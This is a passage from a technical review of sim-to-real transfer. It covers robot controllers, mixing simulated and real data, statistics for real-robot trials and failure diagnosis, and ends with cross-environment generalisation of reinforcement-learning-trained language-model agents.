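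y = [1 + ΔP/(1 + PK)] · F · r + [P/(1 + PK)] · d

where r is the commanded angle, F the simulated response, P the real motor's response, ΔP the relative error of the motor model, K the feedback gain and d the disturbance. A large K shrinks both error terms, which leaves y ≈ F·r. In practice, the motor's speed and torque limits restrict how closely it can follow.

The table shows the average distance between the hand of a real seven-joint arm and its simulated path as the arm traced a figure of eight.

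| Joint controller | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Factory controller | 37 mm |
| Tuned spring-and-damper controller | 4.7 mm |
| New controller without the observer | 2.6 mm |
| New controller with the observer | 1.3 mm |

The full method reduces the error by 96.5% compared with the factory controller. Much of that comes from replacing a poor baseline, since the tuned controller alone reduces the error by 87%. The further reduction from the tuned controller's 4.7 mm to the full method's 1.3 mm, or 72%, is a fairer measure of what the new design adds. Each figure comes from five trials.

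Yamamori and colleagues also tried ASAP on the arm and found it little better than the factory controller. This is weak evidence against ASAP, because they used their own reproduction on a very different robot. They also describe ASAP as adding the correction to the deployed action, whereas Gao and colleagues remove the correction before deployment.

The same controller let a wheeled robot climb a slope and a humanoid walk forwards, but neither demonstration included a comparison. The humanoid's training also included wide randomisation, so the controller alone may not explain its success.

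The method needs a rough motor model, which Yamamori and colleagues obtained from a swing test. Their "zero-shot" policy therefore relies on a small hardware measurement, though engineers can reuse that measurement for every motor of the same type. The method assumes constant inertia at each joint, which is reasonable for their high-geared motors but not for low-geared ones. It also does not account for a misplaced camera or a slippery floor.

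### Co-training on simulated and real data

Co-training puts real data directly into the policy's training set. Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, so it may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The training loss is a weighted average:

loss = α · loss on real data + (1 − α) · loss on simulated data

(*HyperSim* uses α for the simulated share, so readers need to check which convention a paper follows.)

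Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object into place using camera images. They added 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations and tried several values of α.

| Real demonstrations | Success with real data only | Best success with co-training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
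| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement |

When real data were scarce, co-training raised success two- to sevenfold. These multiples are probably too high, since each comes from the best of several mixtures, evaluated in only 20 trials. But every mixture tested with 10 or 50 real demonstrations beat real data alone.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of more simulated data by using a second simulator in place of the real robot and running 200 trials per policy. Success rose with the number of simulated demonstrations and then levelled off, and only more data from the target system raised the maximum success rate. Their fitted curves imply that doubling the target data cuts the squared error in predicted actions by about 33%, while doubling the simulated data cuts it by about 18%. They suggest that simulated demonstrations help by covering situations missing from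 the real ones, which would explain why adding more eventually stops helping.

Accurate physics mattered more than perfect images. Removing the difference in physics between the two simulators improved success by 15.5%. Removing only the visual difference made the policy slightly worse, because the images no longer indicated which physics applied. Adding a label that identified the source of each example restored performance.

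Mixing simulated and real data also helped in other studies, but not always. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), average success on a real robot hand was 32.0% with simulated data only, 54.0% with real data only and 71.3% with both. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that simulated data helped even when they differed noticeably from the real data. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), increasing the amount of simulated data from one to five times the amount of real data raised one method's success from 0.3 to 0.5 on a difficult task, while another method's success stayed at zero with every mixture.

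Adding real data can also lower performance. On one humanoid robot task in *Zero-HLM* (2026), a policy trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, fewer than a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone. A remaining visual difference may have limited the mixture, according to the paper. Training a simulation-only policy as well is therefore a useful check on whether the real data help.

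### Fine-tuning on hardware

In fine-tuning, a policy trained in simulation continues to train on real data. With recorded demonstrations, this seems to work less well than co-training, which mixes simulated and real data. Wei and colleagues found that co-training beat training in simulation and then fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning a co-trained policy did not consistently improve it. In a comparison on the robot hand, fine-tuning also had a lower and more variable success rate than co-training.

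Continued reinforcement learning on the robot can correct errors that don't appear in any simulator, because it trains on the real results of the robot's actions. This training also needs a reward that real sensors can measure, a way to reset the task and protection against damage. The cart controller that broke a wheel within two seconds shows why engineers usually try less demanding options first. Exploratory policies from simulation, as used by Wagenmaker and colleagues, can reduce the number of attempts needed.

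### More randomisation or more measurement

It makes sense to measure quantities that stay the same, such as the length of a robot's leg, and to randomise those that change between uses, such as its load. Wear and heat also change a robot, so even after a careful measurement, training needs to allow for some variation around the measured value, or the measurement needs to be repeated.

Before widening a range, an engineer can replay real recordings in the simulator, using recordings kept out of the fit. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap in a similar way, as the average difference between simulated and real next states over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. The pattern of the errors helps to show what to do next:

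- If the errors are small and irregular, further measurement will add little, and a narrow range around the fitted values is probably enough.
- If they grow with speed, load or posture, the simulator is missing an effect. A better model, a learned correction or a joint controller is likely to help more than a wider range.
- If the best-fitting settings differ between days or robots, the range should cover that variation.
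- If several combinations of settings fit equally well, the engineer should record a different movement. If that is impossible, training should include all the combinations that fit.

The value of measuring the real system also depends on the number of deployment sites. For one robot arm bolted to a factory floor, an afternoon of measurement may help more than months of tuning randomisation ranges. A company that sells robots to thousands of homes can't measure every home's floor, but it can measure a sample, randomise over the variation it finds and test in homes that supplied no data.

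## Testing on real robots and tracing failures

Trials on real robots are the most direct evidence that a policy transfers. But they are slow, so researchers usually run only a few, often on one robot in one room. It is also hard to tell from a poor score what went wrong. Three studies from 2026 show how far simulated and real results can differ.

### A humanoid that sprints

*Push the Limit* trained a 1.8 m humanoid with 17 joints to stand, turn, walk and run. The simulator varied friction, motor properties, the robot's mass (by up to 5 kg either way), its centre of mass and the command delay (from 0 to 20 milliseconds). The same controller then ran in Gazebo, a second simulator, and on the real robot.

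When commanded to run at 6.5 m/s in Gazebo, the robot ran within about 0.1 m/s of that speed, although the fastest command in training was 5.5 m/s. On an athletics track, a real robot commanded to run at 7.0 m/s covered 100 m in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s, or between 6.9 and 7.4 m/s if the time is rounded to the nearest second. A smaller humanoid trained with the same method took 22 seconds.

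The paper reports one timed sprint per robot, which shows that the speed is possible but not how often the robot would fall. The paper also doesn't give a performance gap between simulation and the real robot, because the commands differed and nobody measured the real robot's ground speed at 6.5 m/s. The robot in the timed sprint weighed 60 kg, compared with 70 kg in the simulations. Unless the team retrained the policy for the lighter body, the robot was 5 kg lighter than any in training.

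At 5.5 m/s, the robot leaned more than 25° into a turn both in simulation and on hardware. Its turning radius of 24.2 m at 6.5 m/s and its responses to pushes were measured only in the Gazebo simulator. It recovered from every push at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways pushes. At top speed the hip and knee motors were close to their torque limits, so they had little torque left for recovery. The timed sprints included no pushes and did not cover the rough and sloping ground used in training.

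### An arm that learns from many starting states

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to insert a peg, screw in a table leg and push a drawer into its box. Their method, OmniReset, starts simulated episodes at many stages of the task, with the hand reaching for the object, touching it or holding it, or with the object almost in place. The policy therefore practises the final steps from the beginning of training and doesn't have to discover them by chance.

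The first policy for each task received exact object positions. A second policy learned to imitate it from camera images, using 80,000 simulated attempts, and then ran on the real arm. The simulator varied friction, masses, motor properties, camera positions, textures and lighting.

| Task | Exact positions, simulated | Camera images, simulated | Camera images, real | 95% interval for real success | Real success at first try |
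|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 95% | 55% | 35 of 41 (85%) | 72% to 93% | 22% |
| Table leg | 94% | 44% | 31 of 55 (56%) | 43% to 69% | 44% |
| Drawer | 90% | 84% | 8 of 52 (15%) | 8% to 28% | 6% |

Of the three camera policies, the drawer policy scored highest in simulation and lowest on the real robot. For comparison, a policy trained by imitation on 100 real demonstrations succeeded only once on each task.

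The peg policy did better on the real arm than in simulation, probably because the real test was more lenient. Yin and colleagues counted a real trial as a failure only if a person had to step in. The robot could drop the peg and try again, and if it stopped moving for two seconds, a separate routine opened the gripper. They also excluded trials in which the arm tore a fixture loose. If five of those trials involved the peg, counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 85% to 76%.

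The team called the transfer zero-shot, but under the stricter definition it was domain adaptation, because they had measured this particular arm before training and fitted the simulator's joint friction, inertia and delay to its movements.

The real tests also covered less variation than the training. A lamp kept the lighting constant, whereas the simulator used 920 lighting conditions. Strips or brackets held the fixed parts in place, and a cut-out in the mat lined the drawer up with its box. The mat was soft silicone, which the simulator had no setting for. However, the team deliberately placed some objects in difficult positions, such as stacked or close to the robot's base, and some of these positions may have been outside the training range. The team did not test a second arm, loose fixtures or changing light.

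### A cart that swings up a pendulum

After their first controller broke a wheel, Xu and Tran added a filter that moves the motor voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the network's command at each 0.01-second step. The filter limits the voltage change to about 3 volts in 0.05 seconds, whereas the first controller had changed it by nearly 20.

They then trained more controllers and simulated 100 attempts per controller, with and without noise in the sensors and commands. In the randomised runs below, the ranges widened gradually during training.

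| Settings varied in training | Reached upright, no noise | Reached upright, strong noise | On the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two controllers) | 100 and 100 | 83 and 82 | Failed |
| All physical settings, ±10% | 100 | 88 | Failed |
| Four settings, ±10% | 100 | 88 | Failed |
| Three motor settings, ±5% | 100 | 100 | Worked |

The noise-free test did not distinguish between the controllers, but the successful one ranked first in the strong-noise test. This is weak evidence because each controller comes from a single training run, although Yin and colleagues found something similar. They trained several policies per task, chose the one that succeeded most often in simulation with noise added to its commands, and found that this success rate matched real performance well.

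Average reward was a poor measure of success. One controller that never got the pendulum upright in simulation averaged about −915, while another that succeeded every time averaged −1,329. This may be because every step has a negative reward, so if an episode ends when the cart leaves the track, a quick crash loses fewer points than a proper attempt. The scores are consistent with this explanation. A hanging pendulum loses about 10 points per step and leaving the track carries a 100-point penalty, so a crash after 0.8 seconds would score about −900.

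The successful controller usually took 15 to 40 seconds to get the real pendulum stable and upright. In simulation, the pendulum came near upright after about 2 seconds, but that measure did not require it to stay there. Xu and Tran don't report how many swing-ups they attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They also found the working controller by trying every controller on the cart, which makes the cart part of the validation set, so a test of generalisation would need another cart, or at least another pendulum.

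### What a real success rate can show

For n trials with an observed success rate p̂, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 successes in 200 trials, it runs from 85% to 93%. A single success in a single trial gives 21% to 100%, which is about as much as one sprint can say about reliability.

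Comparing two policies is harder. Suppose one succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 14. If both were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. Measuring rare failures takes even more trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without a fall. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) reports that most studies evaluate a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials.

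The interval also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A delivery robot might succeed 95% of the time on each of four floors and 20% of the time on a fifth, averaging 80%. A hundred trials on one of those four floors would probably give a narrow interval around 95%. But those trials sample only one floor and one robot, so they are closer to one observation than a hundred as evidence about other floors.

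Spreading the same number of trials over several floors is therefore a better test of domain generalisation, even though the score for each floor is less precise. Five randomly chosen floors have a 67% chance of including at least one difficult floor, and ten have an 89% chance. The same argument applies to robots, since two machines of the same model can differ in wear and calibration.

### Does the simulator put policies in the right order?

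Developers often need to know only which of several policies is best. A simulator can help with this even if its success rates are wrong, as long as it ranks the policies correctly. Developers check the ranking by running the same policies in simulation and on the robot under matched conditions.

One measure is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores, which Aljalbout and colleagues call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. If it is near zero, an improvement in simulation is little evidence of improvement on the robot. Even when it is high, relying on the simulator can still lead to the most important mistake, choosing the wrong policy. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 10% of real trials and in 75%, 80% and 10% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.99, but the policy that does best in simulation is second best on the robot.

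Spearman correlation compares only the rankings, but as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, it ignores how far apart the swapped policies really are. Both that paper and *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also use the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [1 if the simulator reverses policies i and j, otherwise 0]

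where Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i and N is the number of policies. For each policy, it finds the largest real difference that the simulator got the wrong way round, then averages over the policies. In the example it is only 3.3 percentage points, because the swapped policies are nearly equally good. If the simulator had reversed the whole ranking, it would be 68 points.

Recent simulators built from scans of real scenes rank policies better than they predict success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulated ranking of three policies matched the real one on both tasks tested, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. However, nearly all the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. Three policies have only six possible orders, so guessing would get both rankings right about once in 36 attempts.

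The simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) ranked two policies in the same order as the real-robot tests in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. In the ninth comparison, the two policies had success rates of 40% and 35% on real robots, and 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. The real difference is so small that the real ranking could be wrong. Because all nine comparisons use the same two policies, a simulator biased towards one of them might also do well.

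Developers should repeat the check when they change the training method, because a simulator that ranks ordinary policies correctly may still give its highest score to a policy that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

If simulated scores are informative but biased, a small number of real trials can correct them. The method of Badithela and colleagues, SureSim, gives every real trial a simulated twin with the same object and starting position. It then runs many more simulations without a real counterpart:

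estimate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose that 60 real trials average 0.62, their matching simulations average 0.71, and all 760 simulations average 0.70. The simulator overestimates performance by 0.09 on the matched trials, so subtracting 0.09 from 0.70 gives an estimate of 0.61 for real performance. The extra simulations reduce the random error in the average across all simulations, and the matched trials correct the simulator's bias.

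The method helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores do. If σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is their correlation across pairs, this requires

ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

When simulated and real scores vary equally, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5. This correlation measures whether one policy succeeds and fails on the same objects in simulation and in the real world, unlike the correlation used to rank policies.

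Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items. The policies came from imitation learning, but the statistics don't depend on how a policy was trained. For a policy trained only with a tomato, the correlation was 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval of the same width by more than 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they tested the second policy only from easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

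To make the pairs match better, they averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. The guarantee also assumes that the real and additional simulated objects come from the same distribution. The real objects were about 120 items the team had collected, while the additional simulated ones came from an online library. The team removed library objects with no real counterpart, but this does not make the distributions identical.

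*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to fine manipulation. *X4Val* (2026) instead trains a network to predict real results. The network can learn from old logs or trials in other places, even when no real trial has a matching simulation. *X4Val* uses control variates, which scale the correction according to how closely the prediction tracks real results. Control variates need care with small samples. In tests by Badithela and colleagues, intervals from an earlier version missed the true value more often as the number of simulations grew.

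Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulation to decide how much each real trial counts. Before a trial, a set of randomised simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. A more confident prediction leads to a larger "bet", and the final estimate is the average of the real results weighted by the bets. It has a lower expected squared error than the plain average of n trials exactly when

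σ²/n − Σ wₜ²σₜ² > (Σ wₜβₜ)²

where σ² is the overall variance of the results, wₜ is the weight of trial t and σₜ² is the variance of results with that weight. The bias βₜ is the difference between the average result at that weight and the true average. The left side is the reduction in random error, and the right side is the squared bias that the weighting introduces.

The method needs some results to be more predictable than others, because unequal weights can only increase the random error when every trial is equally noisy. The simulators don't have to resemble the real robot closely as long as their predictions are informative.

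### Finding the cause of a failure

Engineers can narrow down the cause of a failure by recording timestamped commands and sensor readings, along with a video, for each trial. This is better than changing the randomisation ranges after every failed trial, because the ranges may not be the cause.

The first test is to replay the robot's commands in the simulator, starting from the recorded real state. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

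E = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

where the sum runs over the T steps of the recording. The policy plays no part in the replay, so a large error points to the simulator. Yin and colleagues used a similar comparison to calibrate their arm. With joint friction, inertia and delay at their default values of zero, the simulated joints were off by about 7°, and fitting these values reduced the error to under 2°.

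Small errors add up when recorded commands are replayed in a simulator, and a simulated walking robot may soon fall because the commands cannot respond to its movements. Restarting the simulation from the recorded state every fraction of a second avoids this. The replay also tests only the movements in the recording, so a simulator that reproduces slow reaching may still simulate a fast throw inaccurately.

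Next, the engineer compares the sensor streams by putting the simulated robot in the same pose as the real one and running the policy on each set of readings. If the policy's commands differ sharply, it is reacting to some difference in the readings, such as the colour of the table or an offset in a joint sensor.

Engineers need to measure delay separately, from the moment a sensor takes a reading to the moment the motor responds. On Yin and colleagues' arm, the cameras took about 30 milliseconds to deliver an image, and processing and the policy's computation took about 5 milliseconds each. The arm moved smoothly with this total delay of 40 milliseconds. When the team slowed the policy's computation from 5 milliseconds to 60, the movements became jittery and performance was much worse. An engineer can add the same delay in simulation to see whether it produces the same jitter.

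The way a robot fails can suggest where to look for the cause. Aljalbout and colleagues link jitter or unresponsiveness near zero speed to the motor electronics, freezing or jerky fallback motions to communication delays, and performance that drifts over time to wear or heat.

Testing components separately narrows the search further, and the arm study already does this in part. For the peg, replacing exact positions with camera images lowered simulated success from 95% to 55%, so learning from images accounted for much of the difficulty. For the drawer, the same change lowered success by only 6 points, while moving to the real arm lowered it by 69. To find out whether the real camera images caused that drop, an engineer could put tracking markers on the drawer and run the policy that uses exact positions. If it still failed, the next things to check would be the controller and the contact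 between the gripper and the drawer. Yin and colleagues suspect small control errors, because the policy has to flip the drawer before pushing it in.

Finally, the engineer should check that the simulated and real tests count success in the same way. The engineer should compare their time limits, retries, exclusions and required final positions, and watch some trials counted as successes as well as the failures. For the peg, allowing retries raises the real success rate from 22% to 85%.

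### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate simulator | Replayed commands produce a different movement, even with the best-fitting settings |
| Training range too narrow | The simulator reproduces the failure at the measured settings, which are outside the training range |
| Over-cautious policy | The policy is also slow or weak in simulation, and one trained on a narrower range does better under the same conditions |
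| Exploited simulator error | The simulated score drops after a small change to the physics engine, time step or noise, and the policy relies on a movement that fails on the robot |
| Wrong success measure | Similar movements get different scores, or the score is high although the task has not been done |

The block-pushing robot can show several of these signs. Suppose it trained on friction from 0.5 to 1.0 and sends the block 2.31 m on a real floor. If the simulator gives the same distance when set to the floor's measured friction of 0.3, its physics is right and the training range was too narrow. If slow and fast pushes on one floor require different friction values to match, the simulator's friction model is wrong. If a robot trained on friction from 0.2 to 1.0 stops the block 0.46 m short at a friction of 0.75, both in simulation and on the real floor, its wide training range has made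 it too cautious.

Exploitation is harder to recognise because the policy looks skilful in simulation. In one version of Yin and colleagues' simulator, the gripper's joints could flex like springs, unlike the real ones, and a policy could exploit this. They fixed this by linking the joints rigidly. Some peg policies also learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but required timing that the real gripper could not reliably match.

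The pendulum controllers show why it helps to look for signs of a cause before choosing a remedy. Xu and Tran suggest that randomising too many settings may have harmed the controllers that failed. In simulation, however, the controller trained with all settings randomised got near upright in 2.06 seconds, the same time as the successful one, so it does not show the usual sign of over-caution. The controllers trained without randomisation also failed on the cart. Replaying the recorded voltages would show whether the simulator modelled the cart's motion incorrectly.

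The first controller's failure is easier to explain. When Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulation, the controller switched as violently as it had on the real cart. Training had therefore left out noise, which the simulator could represent. The simulator could not represent the broken wheel, so adding noise alone would not have taught the controller to protect it. Filtering the voltage dealt with that problem directly.

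A failure can have several causes, so the engineer should make one change at a time and repeat the failed trial after each change. If the trial succeeds, the repair works on the robot and floor used to find the fault. To test whether the repair generalises, the engineer needs to try it on a robot or floor that was not used in the diagnosis.

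## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Language models that act as agents raise the same problem as robots trained in simulation. A company may train a model by reinforcement learning in games and in simulated shops and households, then use it with office software that resembles none of them. At each step the model reads a description of the state, as text or an image, and writes an action such as "open fridge".

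Several of the studies below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score:

advantage = (return − average return of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the text from above-average attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task.

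### When a domain is a whole environment

A robot's contexts usually share numerical settings such as friction, so an engineer can widen the training range or measure how far a test lies outside it. A shop and a box-pushing puzzle share no such setting. The environment's name could serve as the context, but names have no order, and a new name is a value that never appeared in training, which Kirk and colleagues rank as the hardest kind of test. The bound C/ν doesn't help either, because it requires some probability of training on environments close to the test environment, and nobody has a useful measure of the distance between a shop and a puzzle.

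It is also hard to establish that an environment is unseen. Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on large amounts of text, which may include the rules or even the source code of a public benchmark. In practice, "unseen" usually means only that the environment was not used during reinforcement learning.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in-domain tests, which use new tasks from a training environment, from out-of-domain tests, which use an environment that supplied no training tasks. It counts moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain, but moving from shopping to mathematics as out-of-domain.

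Other papers use the labels differently. *SEED* (July 2026) uses "cross-domain generalization" for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's results on unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, whereas Liu, Guan and colleagues count a similar ALFWorld test as in-domain. *Connect the Dots* (June 2026) avoids the confusion by testing its trained models separately on harder tasks in the training domains and on new domains, and reports some improvement on both.

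### Losses outside the training environment

In a study published in January 2026, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. In WebShop, the agent finds a product that matches a request, and in Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in SciWorld, it performs similar actions in a science laboratory, with more tools and longer experiments.

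The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so a drop in performance there would have gone undetected. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the second to copy expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. Each main run then lasted 150 steps, and they repeated every experiment three times.

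The table gives success rates for the second starting model.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training greatly improved the model's score in the environment it was trained in but lowered its scores in all the others below their values before training, an effect called negative transfer.

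However, the starting model had already practised on material from every environment except Sokoban. Most of the table therefore measures how much the model forgot. Only the Sokoban column tests an environment absent from all the agent training. Results for the first starting model give mixed evidence about new environments. After training in WebShop, its success rate fell from 25.8% to 10.8% in ALFWorld but rose from 12.5% to 12.8% in Sokoban.

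### Which training environments did least harm

Liu, Guan and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that were associated with smaller losses, and identified the amount of information in each state, measured in characters, and the difficulty of planning, measured by the average length of an attempt. The table adds the average change in the other three environments, calculated from the results above.

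| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The two environments with the smallest losses have both long states and long attempts. Realism mattered less. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, left the model with a higher success rate in SciWorld (13.0%) than training in ALFWorld did (10.0%), even though ALFWorld's chores are much more like SciWorld's experiments.

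Four environments are too few to establish what causes transfer. The planning measure is also questionable because it counts each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. It ranks the environments in the same order as the starting model's failure rate, so it may mostly reflect how often that model failed.

Another explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more. To test this, the researchers trained a model in Sokoban for 300 steps, until its gain there (68.4 points) exceeded the gain from ALFWorld training. The Sokoban model still did better than the ALFWorld model in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but the two were about equal in SciWorld (9.7% and 10.0%). The amount learned may therefore explain part of the difference, but not all of it.

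### Irrelevant text, reasoning and demonstrations

Liu, Guan and colleagues' first remedy resembles the random backgrounds used to train robots. In half of the attempts, they added text unrelated to the goal, such as a remark that the wall is blue, while keeping the actions, rewards and rules the same. They suggest increasing the amount of added text until in-domain success starts to fall.

For the two Llama starting models, the added text raised the success rate in 11 of 15 out-of-domain comparisons and lowered it in three. The largest gain, from 15.0% to 24.8%, was in WebShop after training on Sokoban. But in 14 of the 15 cases the model still did worse than before reinforcement learning, so the added text mainly reduced the performance lost in training. Another suggestion is to paste shopping pages into household tasks, but the same shop then can't be used for a zero-shot test.

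Written reasoning had a larger effect in some cases. After ALFWorld training, the second starting model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned step by step before acting, and in 1.0% when it gave actions directly. Reasoning wasn't necessary for good in-domain results, as the first starting model reached 77.0% in ALFWorld without it and 73.0% with it. It didn't always help in unfamiliar environments either, since models trained in WebShop did better in Sokoban without it.

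Training a model to copy demonstrations before reinforcement learning helped preserve its performance in the environments that the demonstrations covered. Reinforcement learning on Sokoban reduced WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model that had not copied demonstrations, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model that had. The demonstrations did not include Sokoban, and there the effect was reversed. Reinforcement learning on WebShop reduced the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model that had copied demonstrations, but left the other model's score almost unchanged.

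### Small gains with other models

Training an agent in one environment can improve its performance in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct in five environments, one at a time. In the environments left out of training, scores rose by an average of 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Gains in the training environments were more than ten times as large.

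Results conflict even for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 but lowered the Llama models' success on WebShop. One plausible reason is that the Llama models had already learned basic habits, such as writing valid actions, during their preparation, while the Qwen models could still learn them from any environment.

Transfer was strongest when the training and test tasks required similar skills. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because it learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training it instead in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on this list. That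 can't be the whole explanation, because BabyAI training raised the smaller model's score from 15.3 to 28.4.

### The Gym-V transfer matrix

Meng, Du and colleagues' *Gym-V* (March 2026) provides 179 generated environments that show their state as images. For the main transfer experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on one of six categories of single-step task. They kept two environments per category for testing, so even the results within a category come from environments not used in training.

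The first row gives the untrained model's score out of 100, and the others give the change after training.

| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
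| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Training on one category of tasks improved the score in a different category in 25 of 30 cases. Meng and colleagues conclude that training on a broad range of skills transfers to other categories, but that narrow training can lower scores there. Training on geometry, their example of narrow training, lowered the score in three of the other five categories. Many geometry tasks reduce to reading one number off a drawing, whereas cognition tasks cover more varied skills, such as rotating shapes and completing patterns.

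The paper ranks the categories by adding up the positive changes in each row, which puts Cognition first with 33.1. Half of that total is improvement within Cognition. If each category's own column is excluded, Algorithmic leads with 27.8 and Cognition drops to fifth with 16.4. That ranking is unfair to Cognition, because Cognition's total loses the column in which most other categories made their largest gains. On the four columns other than Cognition and Algorithmic, Cognition is slightly ahead of Algorithmic, by 14.2 to 12.3.

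Geometry ranks last by either sum, but it also has the fewest environments, with six left for training against 21 for Puzzles. Cognition had only eight, so the number of environments can't fully explain the results. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary the range of skills while keeping the number of environments fixed.

A second experiment used four games that take many steps. In FrozenLake, the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge them. Training on FrozenLake raised the same Qwen model's score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered its 2048 score from 0.2 to −2.5. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model learned cautious, local moves, whereas 2048 requires the player to reorganise the whole board.

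They did not test that explanation. The model could barely play 2048 to begin with, and training on 2048 itself raised its score only to 6.2. The other 11 transfers between games were positive, including a rise from 0.3 to 26.0 in FrozenLake after training on 2048.

### Adding more environments

Training in more environments can improve generalisation, but only up to a point. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (August 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on increasingly large sets from a pool of 200 visual environments, built partly from Gym-V. Success in 30 held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment supplied 256 training samples whatever the set size, so less practice per environment doesn't explain the fall.

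Training one model on all six tasks lowered performance more when the tasks were presented as images than as text. On the image versions, the single model averaged 43.2%, compared with 48.4% for separate models. On the text versions, the averages were 69.5% and 70.4%. The rules were the same in both formats, so the larger loss came from having to learn to read the images as well as solve the tasks.

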